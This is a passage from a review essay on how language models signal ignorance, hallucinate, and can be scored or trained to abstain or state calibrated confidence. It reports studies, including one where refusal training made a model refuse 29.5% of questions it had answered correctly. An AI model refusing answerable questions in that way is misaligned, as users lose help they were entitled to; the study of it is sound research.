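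The features reveal little about a particular answer, though. In the statements that Ferrando and colleagues used to find them, the name came before the property the model had to supply, so the features at the name couldn't depend on whether that property was a player's birthplace or his date of birth. The features also had only a slight effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for names it didn't know.

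A different feature, measured after the whole question, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 in an older Gemma chat model. In ordinary documents, this feature is active where something is undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. It may therefore be a general feature for unknown things that the model also uses when it is unsure.

### Declining by default

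Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. On this account, when a user asks a question, features that lead the model to reply that it has too little information are active by default. When the question is about something the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature suppresses this default and the model answers. Nothing suppresses it for Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know, so the model declines to say which sport he plays. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model quite consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

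Haiku's default of not answering seems to come from its training as an assistant. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Vandeventer and colleagues say that language models don't abstain by default. They may be right about base models, but in Haiku, answering requires a special signal.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, which partly suppressed the default. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined. It also declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher, without any intervention.

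This is a plausible explanation of some hallucinations, but it rests on case studies of a few prompts. The researchers usually had to change features far beyond their normal range to get a clear effect, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse to answer the question about Jordan. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

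In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) later found a similar influence in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, by steering it along a single direction that separates familiar from unfamiliar names. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals of questions about well-known Polish people and places from 24% to 100%, and steering towards familiarity cut refusals for unknown ones from 73% to zero.

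Familiarity is only a first check in people, according to Koriat and Levy-Sadot. Someone who recognises a name can still decline to answer if nothing more comes to mind. Haiku's answer about Karpathy suggests that the model either lacked this second check or didn't use it.

### Errors that look like recall

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) present the strongest evidence against an internal signal of truth. They argue that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned, and that it can recall a misleading association in much the same way as a fact.

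Barack Obama, for example, has strong links to Chicago. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a real association to answer the wrong question, since he was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues contrast this with a model that has learned nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston and says that she was born in Portland. (Their example of a correct use of the association is that Obama studied in Chicago. In fact he taught there, so they seem to have made the kind of mistake they are describing.)

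To separate these two types of error, they gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual statements to complete. Whenever a model got one wrong, they blocked attention from the later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows with the difference between them. Blocking "Barack Obama" should change the probabilities a lot if the answer depends on him, while blocking "Brenda Johnston" should change them little if the model would have named a similar city for anyone.

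An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The Karpathy answer would probably count as associated, since the model seems to have chosen a deep learning paper because that is his field.

The researchers then tested how well several detectors could separate each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA:

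| Basis of the detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's popularity on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every detector worked well on unassociated errors and much worse on associated ones, where token probability was no better than chance. The results for Mistral were similar.

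Wikipedia page views (last row) contain no information about what happened inside the model, yet they separated unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the probes did. Most unassociated errors concern obscure subjects, so a probe could do well on them just by detecting obscurity. This doesn't work for associated errors, which, like correct answers, tend to be about famous people and places.

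Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to refuse. In one version, they paired 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals and kept the original answers to 1,000 questions the model had got right. In the other, they used associated errors instead. They then tested each version on new questions:

| Trained to refuse | Refused on associated errors | Refused on unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
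| Unassociated errors | 28% | 82% |
| Associated errors | 33% | 23.5% |

The model that learned from unassociated errors also refused to answer 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly before. It was therefore no more likely to refuse when it would have made an associated error than when it would have been right. Training on associated errors hardly helped, which suggests that they share no internal signal that the model could learn to use.

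Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because of how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated only if it depended on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer did, so associated errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. They acknowledge this, but they also found similarities that the sorting didn't guarantee. For instance, activations at the subject's name were about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers, and up to about 5% weaker for unassociated errors.

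The best probe's AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance, so the activations contained some information about whether a recalled answer was true. The researchers didn't test stated confidence, but it is unlikely to be a good guide to associated errors if the activations contain so little information about them.

Even a signal that detected only unassociated errors would be useful. Only 29% of LLaMA's answers were correct. If it had declined exactly the questions on which it made unassociated errors, 71% of its remaining answers would have been correct. The rest would have been errors that the signal couldn't detect, and readers might trust them more because the model had declined so many questions.

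### Evidence from larger models

The two models in this study are small by the standards of 2026, and a leading model would be very unlikely to say that Obama was born in Chicago. Larger models still make mistakes, though, and the important question is whether their internal states during those mistakes resemble their internal states during recall. No one appears to have repeated Cheang and colleagues' sorting on a much larger model, but two other studies address a similar question.

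In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. They trained probes to classify answers as true or false, then blocked attention to the key words of the question. This changed the probe's output for some answers but not for others. In the latter group, the output stayed the same even when the researchers removed the question altogether, so the probe must have relied on the answer itself.

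When the probe's verdict depended on the question, the subject tended to be more popular and the model's answer more accurate. This fits the view that models answer differently when they recall a fact than when they have nothing to recall. But Cheang and colleagues sorted answers by what the *model's answer* depended on, whereas these researchers sorted them by what the *probe* depended on, so their results don't show whether associated errors are any easier to detect in a model with 70 billion parameters.

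*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.87 for probes that detect invented names and similar details in long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.71 for a method based on how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. The probes did well on a larger model, but this doesn't conflict with Cheang and colleagues' findings. If a detector scored 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, and the errors occurred in the same proportions as in LLaMA, its overall score would be 0.89. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two types separately because a detector can have a high overall score and still perform poorly on associated errors.

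### Models that could give a vaguer answer

A speaker who doesn't know the exact answer can often give a less specific one that is still true. Someone unsure where the cyclist Allan Peiper was born might say "somewhere in Australia" rather than guess a state. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) names this move after Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers try to be informative but say only what they have grounds for. The vaguer answer also satisfies the knowledge norm, and tells the reader more than "I don't know" would.

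The researchers tested the Pythia family of models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so they could check how often a sample of names appeared in it. The typical real name appeared between about 100 and 2,000 times, depending on the type of fact, and the typical invented name appeared at most twice.

A probe on the activations at the end of a name distinguished real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.90 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. Another probe, applied just before the model's answer, predicted whether that answer would be specific or generic. Although both signals were present in their activations, the models mostly gave specific answers about invented people too.

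One explanation is that a model's first word constrains the rest of its answer. To test this, the researchers supplied complete answers and measured how surprising they were to each model. Some answers were vague but true, such as "a region in his country", and others were specific and false. The smallest models preferred the vague answers, but the larger ones preferred the specific ones. More background about the person strengthened the preference for specific answers, even when the person was invented.

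Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information needed to fall back on a vaguer answer but lack a policy that uses it. This seems right for Pythia, but the Pythia models are base models, and nothing in their training rewards such a policy. A document that begins "Allan Peiper was born in" nearly always continues with the name of a place, because a writer who didn't know the place would leave the sentence out. A specific guess is therefore a sensible prediction of the text, even if it is probably false. Chat models such as Gemma 2 and Haiku use a signal of unfamiliarity to decline to answer. The same experiment on chat models would show whether they can also use that signal to choose a vaguer answer.

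### What the signals track

Familiarity is the best-supported interpretation of the name features. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared familiarity with accuracy in four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model. The study asked about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 with invented names, and measured how concentrated the model's activations were before it answered.

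| Size of model | AUROC, famous against invented | Famous athletes answered fully correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 |

Even the smallest model's activations separated famous names from invented ones, but it never got all five of its answers about a famous athlete right. The marking was strict, and a more lenient standard gave the four models 6, 16, 24 and 33 correct. The small models often identified the athlete but added a false achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. No measure reliably separated right from wrong answers about the famous names across the four models. The signal also had almost no effect on behaviour, since the models refused only twice in 2,520 answers.

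The signal can't mainly be a response to invented names looking odd, because it separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as well. But the form of a name probably has some effect, since the signal also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82.

Brzezinka's later study of twelve models is further evidence that the signal depends on what a model has learned. The correlation between the familiarity signal and a Polish subject's popularity was 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in a version trained further on Polish text. A signal that only reflected how unusual a name looks wouldn't change in this way.

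Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that the internal signal reflects whether the model has retrieved an association between the subject and the answer, which is more specific than familiarity with the subject. Retrieval and familiarity usually occur together because models have learned more associations about famous subjects. Both differ from expected correctness, which is how likely an answer is to be true given everything the model has learned. The evidence for a general signal of correctness is weaker, although several probes predict correctness better than chance.

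Such probes often don't work on new kinds of question. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found that in two small models the direction separating right from wrong answers to science questions was nearly at right angles to the one for questions about common misconceptions. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes to detect unanswerable questions in six open models with up to 31 billion parameters. Probes trained on maths problems with missing information worked on other problems of that kind, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97. Probes trained on questions nobody can answer, such as whether we invented or discovered maths, were close to chance on one of the maths sets. The gap shrank in some models when the researchers controlled for wording, so they leave open whether the signals are separate.

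Internal signals may also add little to what can be learned from a model's output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong error detector from information about the output, then added the model's internal activations. The AUROC rose by about 0.004 for open answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. The activations may still carry signals about errors, but these small gains make it less likely that models have much hidden knowledge of their own errors.

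These findings show that some chat models have an internal signal of ignorance that affects whether they answer. The signal works best for subjects the models have hardly encountered. If a model declines to answer because a name is unfamiliar, its "I don't know" is based on a clue to its ignorance and can be honest. Familiarity is a poor basis for claiming knowledge, though, because a model can be familiar with Obama and still get his birthplace wrong.

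### How an experiment could tell them apart

Most of these studies compare famous subjects with obscure or invented ones, so familiarity, recall, correctness and knowledge all change together. An experiment to separate them would need questions where some are present and others are absent. The table shows how strong each kind of signal should be for four examples, assuming that each signal tracks its target perfectly and that the model recognises Kalai's name.

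| Question and answer | Familiarity | Recall | Expected correctness | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where was Obama born? "Honolulu" | High | High | High | High |
| Where was Obama born? "Chicago" | High | High | Low | Low |
| When is Kalai's birthday? A guessed date | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Did an obscure chemist win a Nobel Prize? "No" | Low | Low | High | Low |

No two columns are the same, so researchers could find which target a signal fits best by measuring it on hundreds of questions of each type. The chemist case is the most important addition because only it separates expected correctness from knowledge. They should also ask several questions about each person, including some the model can answer and some it can't. The familiarity of the name couldn't explain differences between those answers.

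A measure of what a model knows shouldn't depend on a single answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) counted a fact as known if a model gave it in all six attempts, and as unknown if it never did. When they changed the prompt, the models got between 4% and 24% of the known facts wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be factual and precise.

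A further instruction to ignore any problems in the prompt corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts but only about 1% to 3% of those on unknown facts, so the two types of error seem to be distinct. When the model says "Arctic fox", a signal of stored knowledge should stay high, while a signal of *successful* recall should fall. To check for safety as well, the test should include rewordings and questions about similar subjects.

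The researchers would also have to remove the signal from a capable chat model and see whether the model became worse at choosing which questions to abstain on. If it abstained less often both on questions it could answer and on questions it couldn't, the signal might be only a general reluctance to answer.

The Obama question is a fair test of internal signals, even though no such signal could reveal every falsehood a model has learned. A model that has learned about both Honolulu and Chicago has the information needed to detect the conflict between them.

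## Scoring and training models to abstain

A model can have an internal signal that it doesn't know an answer and still guess, if its training rewards guessing. The Pythia models, for example, internally distinguished real names from invented ones but still gave specific answers about the invented people. Whether a model answers "I don't know" therefore depends partly on how developers score its answers, both in training and in the tests they use to compare models.

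### Why text prediction leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true statements can still make false ones if it closely matches the patterns of its training text but has seen a limited amount of it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revise the argument and add an experiment.

The proof links generating text to classifying statements as valid or false. Anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, which the proof sets at 1 divided by the number of possible errors. A model that classifies badly must also generate errors:

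error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ

The misclassification rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from its training text, as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

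Suppose a model has to complete "Kalai's birthday is" with one of 365 dates and has never seen the right one. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

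For a model that has only learned to predict text, δ should be small, because training adjusts the model's probabilities to match the text. Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration, and it differs from the calibration of stated confidence. A model that replied "I don't know" to every birthday question would have a large δ, since its training text usually gives a date, but its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated.

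The researchers estimate how many facts a model will get wrong by counting the facts that appear exactly once in training, a method borrowed from Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. (The exact bound is about two percentage points lower for 100 million training examples if δ is zero.) Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear in training many times.

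This result assumes that the facts follow no pattern, which is roughly true of birthdays but not of birthplaces, since "Vienna" is a good guess for an Austrian architect. It also doesn't explain some errors. Models have often invented references, even though books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as publishers' sites and CVs. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store references poorly.

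Errors are still not inevitable. The 2025 version of the paper describes a system that answers only what it can find in a database of questions and answers or work out with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and neither does a model that says "I don't know" to every question. Both escape the bound because their responses depart from the training text. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues write that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain on those.

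The model that always abstains is no more honest than the parrot, but it does show that making things up is not mathematically inevitable for a language model. The proof also doesn't depend on models producing text one word at a time, so it doesn't support the argument that next-word prediction makes honest abstention impossible.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Llama correctly named Vienna as Urban's birthplace in seven of twenty attempts, so guessing would earn it 0.35 points on average, while abstaining would earn it none. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit at most. Developers use such scores to choose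 between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining if the expected score, p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So the model should answer only if p, its chance of being right, is greater than t.

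For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. With a 35% chance, Llama would lose 1.6 points by answering the question about Urban. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which would make it worth answering at anything above 67%.)

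Many human exams have used such penalties. The new suggestion is to state the penalty in each question, so that the same model can guess when the penalty is small and abstain when it is large. Kalai and colleagues tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. Each model either answered normally or used a consistency check, in which it produced two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the check lowered every model's score. Gemini's fell from 0.71 to 0.61, although it made fewer errors. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the check raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

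This is good evidence that the grading rule can decide which method looks better. But without the consistency check, the models didn't follow the rule well. They abstained more often when the stated penalty was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. With a penalty, abstaining at the right times raises a model's score, but the model needs a good estimate of its chance of being right to do this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that chatbot users rarely say how much an error would harm them.

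### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also score the stated confidence itself. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. The Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and result, has this property. If a model has probability p of being right and states a confidence of q, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

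A lower score is better. The second term on the right doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the first is zero only if q = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.21 if it states 70%, and 0.29 if it states 98%.

Other scoring rules that look sensible can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain difference between confidence and result, without squaring, the same model, right 70% of the time, would expect a penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would do best by always claiming to be certain.

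A good Brier score doesn't guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Of two models that are each right 70% of the time, Model A states 70% for everything and scores 0.210, while Model B states 99% for right answers and 90% for wrong ones and scores 0.243. Lower scores are better, so training on the Brier score would favour Model A, even though Model B's confidence is much more useful after relabelling.

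In ConfTuner, Li and colleagues adapt the Brier score to confidence that a model writes as text. They calculate the squared error for each number from 0 to 100 and average these errors, weighted by the probability the model gives each number. They prove that a model minimises this average by putting all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. The method needs only a record of which answers were right, not a target confidence for each answer.

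They trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested them on that set and four others. Average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral 8B and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5 7B. AUROC also improved, unlike in the Qwen3-8B experiment by Wang and colleagues. The improvement partly carried over to new kinds of question. Llama's calibration error on trivia fell from 0.190 to 0.039, but Qwen2.5's error on school mathematics hardly changed.

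In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model's answers and its confidence together. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that receive more reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess that happens to be right gets as much reward as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtracted the Brier score from this reward.

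A model can't gain under this reward by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. It would get a perfect Brier score but a total reward of 0, while an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average if the model states its confidence accurately. If Llama had a 35% chance of being right with "Vienna" and a 5% chance with "Zara", the expected rewards would be 0.1225 and 0.0025, so it would do best to say "Vienna" and state 35%.

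The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work here because its penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier score, "Vienna" at 35% would score about −0.30 on average, which is lower than the absurd answer's score.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with paragraphs, and they had removed none, one or both of the relevant ones. They also tested the model on six other sets of questions.

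| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the ordinary reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA, but its stated confidence gave no information about which answers were right. Adding the Brier term corrected much of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy. On HotpotQA, the model could have learned to lower its confidence when a relevant paragraph was missing, which only requires reading the prompt carefully. The AUROC of 0.68 on the other datasets suggests that it learned something more general.

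This result counts against the claim that only a separate component could make stated confidence informative, since Damani and colleagues changed the reward and added no new part to the model. It doesn't show what the model's confidence is based on, which could be a signal about its own knowledge or an estimate of which questions are generally hard. Calibration error on the other sets was still 0.21, and on HotpotQA the token probability of the ordinarily trained model's answers had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.72, than the stated confidence of the model trained with the changed reward.

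### When the training doesn't work

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a failed attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state how likely its answers were to be right. Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, published his plan, including the result that would make him stop, before running the experiment. He had the model answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and used the number of right answers to set the target for its stated confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers.

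AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points because of the filter. The model had got 963 of the questions right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times, with few in between. Removing the questions where its most common answer was wrong therefore removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the model learned to give 95% confidence on every question.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli repeated the training without the filter, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. Another copy, trained with the same targets shuffled between questions, had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement didn't come just from practice at writing confidence numbers. The retrained model nearly always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 77% of the time when it stated 95% and 22% of the time when it stated 5%, so its numbers were still too extreme. Training also lowered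 its accuracy by 7.5 percentage points.

The paper describes this as compressing the information in ten repeated answers, which had an AUROC of 0.999, into one stated number. That comparison is misleading because the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten answers were right, which requires the answer key. Without it, the repeated answers would presumably have been a weaker guide. The main lesson is that a model can't learn to express doubt from examples that don't express any.

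In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting Qwen3-14B to abstain. In one, reinforcement learning trained the model itself to answer or say "IDK". In the other, the model always produced an answer, and a separately trained version of the model, the selector, estimated whether the answer was right and released or withheld it accordingly. For comparison, they also released answers according to the original model's calibrated P(True).

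The scoring followed the threshold rule, with thresholds (t) of 0.65 and 0.85. Every score was Kalai and colleagues' version multiplied by 1 − t, which doesn't change when it is worth answering. The table gives scores for 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over the two thresholds, and scores for 500 questions from another set, NQ-Open.

| | Trivia questions answered | Errors among those answers | Score, trivia | Score, NQ-Open |
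| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, with the threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best version from reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector did best on trivia, where it released more answers than P(True) and made fewer errors. Most of the extra answers came at a threshold of 0.85, where P(True) released only two of the 2,000. At 0.65, the two methods released about the same number, but the selector's error rate was 16.2% and P(True)'s was 23.0%. On NQ-Open, both methods did worse than always abstaining. The selector's AUROC there was a fairly good 0.787, but the researchers had trained and calibrated it on trivia, so the answers it released were right less often than the thresholds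 required.

Reinforcement learning gave unclear results. Terven and colleagues ran four versions three times each, and the differences between versions changed direction from run to run. They suggest this may be because their method compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question. If the model attempts an answer every time, a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one whatever the threshold, so the threshold has no effect on learning until the model happens to abstain.

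An earlier round of their experiments gives clearer support for penalising errors. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B scored 0.034 after training with a penalty and −0.133 after training with the ordinary reward. Training with a penalty should give some advantage, since the test used the same kind of penalty, but the model trained with the ordinary reward scored worse than it would have by never answering.

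The grading was also flawed because it required an exact match with the answer key. A reviewer checked 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting them hardly changed the selector's advantage on trivia and left its average score on NQ-Open slightly below zero.

### What it costs to avoid errors

A model that can't perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones has to withhold some right answers to avoid errors. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong if it answered them all. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below a threshold that keeps 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, it gives 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, an error rate of 12/75, or 16%. A stricter threshold might leave 38 right and 2 wrong, which lowers the error rate to 5% but withholds 32 right answers.

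Which threshold is better depends on the penalty for an error:

| | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers everything | 70 | 30 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Looser threshold | 63 | 12 | 63 | 51 | 27 |
| Stricter threshold | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 |

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call the right answers lost through abstention a "utility tax" in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, a paper from Google Research and Tel Aviv University. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. In the studies of factual questions that they reviewed, most AUROCs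 were between 0.70 and 0.85.

They conjecture that models may never separate truths from errors well enough to avoid this cost, and that most progress on factual questions has come from models learning more facts rather than getting better at recognising what they don't know. The simulation shows how large the cost is at a given AUROC, but it doesn't show that AUROC can't improve, and Terven and colleagues' selector raised it from 0.779 to 0.852 on trivia with fairly modest training. The conjecture is better supported where the internal signal is weak. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse 82% of its errors about unfamiliar subjects, but only 33% of the errors that resembled recall.

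### Hedging instead of abstaining

Yona and colleagues suggest that models should hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers. A strict abstention rule would withhold them all, including the 60% that are right. If the model hedges suitably instead, the reader gets every answer with a warning that it may be wrong.

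The hedge should match the model's internal uncertainty, which Yona and colleagues define by how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably repeat its answer, and "I'm not sure" that it might well give another. Llama's internal confidence in Zara was about 0.15 by a similar measure, so it should have said something like "possibly Zara, but I'm very unsure". Yona and colleagues argue that this is more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model only has to report its own uncertainty accurately, whether or not its answer is correct.

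This would have greatly improved the answer about Urban. It would not help a model that consistently gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, because its report of high confidence would be accurate. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can correct them.

They also redefine a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a suitably hedged error no longer counts. By this definition, a model could stop hallucinating without giving fewer false answers. That seems reasonable if the reader treats a hedged answer as a suggestion to check. But if someone asks about a drug dose, "possibly 50 mg" may be worse than no answer, and a model should probably still abstain in such cases.

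Teaching a model to hedge is hard because the right hedge depends on what the model knows at the time. A training example that teaches it to say "I don't know" about Urban becomes wrong once the model has learned that he came from Vienna. Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem by scoring the model's current answers. Damani and colleagues suggest that their training may have generalized to new questions partly because it had to adapt to a changing model. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model might simply learn to hedge whenever a question contains a rare name.

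### Adding a separate component

A selector is one kind of added component, and Gupta and Choudhary's database of verified facts is another. BeliefBank, which Nora Kassner and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a language model's own answers in a separate memory. A solver looks for stored answers that conflict under a set of rules and changes the ones that are easiest to give up. The system also includes relevant stored answers in new questions to the model. In the researchers' tests, this made the answers more consistent and more accurate.

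Such a memory would help with a model that names Vienna one day and Ljubljana the next. But consistent answers can still be false, and the result depends on the rules. If one rule were "mammals do not lay eggs", the solver would find a conflict in Llama's answers about platypuses and might resolve it by giving up a true one. BeliefBank also doesn't by itself tell the model when to abstain, because a stored answer that conflicts with nothing may still be a guess.

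Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, kept most factual knowledge out of a model so that it would have to rely on outside evidence. Before training, they replaced the names of people, places and other entities in the text with labels such as "PERSON184", so the model could learn how language works but little about any particular person or place. When someone asks a question, the system makes the same replacements in the question and the evidence, then restores the names in the answer. They trained pairs of small models, with up to 3 billion parameters, that differed only in whether the training text contained the names.

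Without any evidence, the largest of these models answered only 3.8% of the questions in one factual test correctly, compared with 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart. With evidence, the models trained without names usually did better. In one comparison, a search program found Wikipedia passages for two models with 1.7 billion parameters:

| | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
| --- | --- | --- |
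| Right answers, NQ | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| Abstentions, NQ | 11% | 19% |
| Right answers, TriviaQA | 52.8% | 63.4% |
| Abstentions, TriviaQA | 10% | 17% |

When the models could choose whether to search, the one trained without names searched on 56% of the NQ questions and gave unsupported answers to 13.2%, compared with 41% and 21.5% for the ordinary model. On questions with supplied text, the confidence of the model trained without names also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.795 compared with 0.756. The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the first token, so this doesn't show that the model would *state* its confidence more accurately.

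The approach makes abstention easier in one respect, because a model that has hardly any facts of its own only has to judge whether the retrieved passage answers the question, not whether it remembers where Urban was born. A user can check that judgement by reading the passage. But the model depends on the search. On a fact-checking test, its score fell from 89.4 when the search found the right passage to 62.7 when it didn't, although the ordinary model did worse in both cases.

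The passage can also be wrong, or it can be about someone else, since several notable people may share the name Joseph Urban. A model that relies on such a passage will give a false answer with good reason to be confident in it, and it could abstain only if it could identify which sources to doubt.

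## Deployed models and the people who read their confidence

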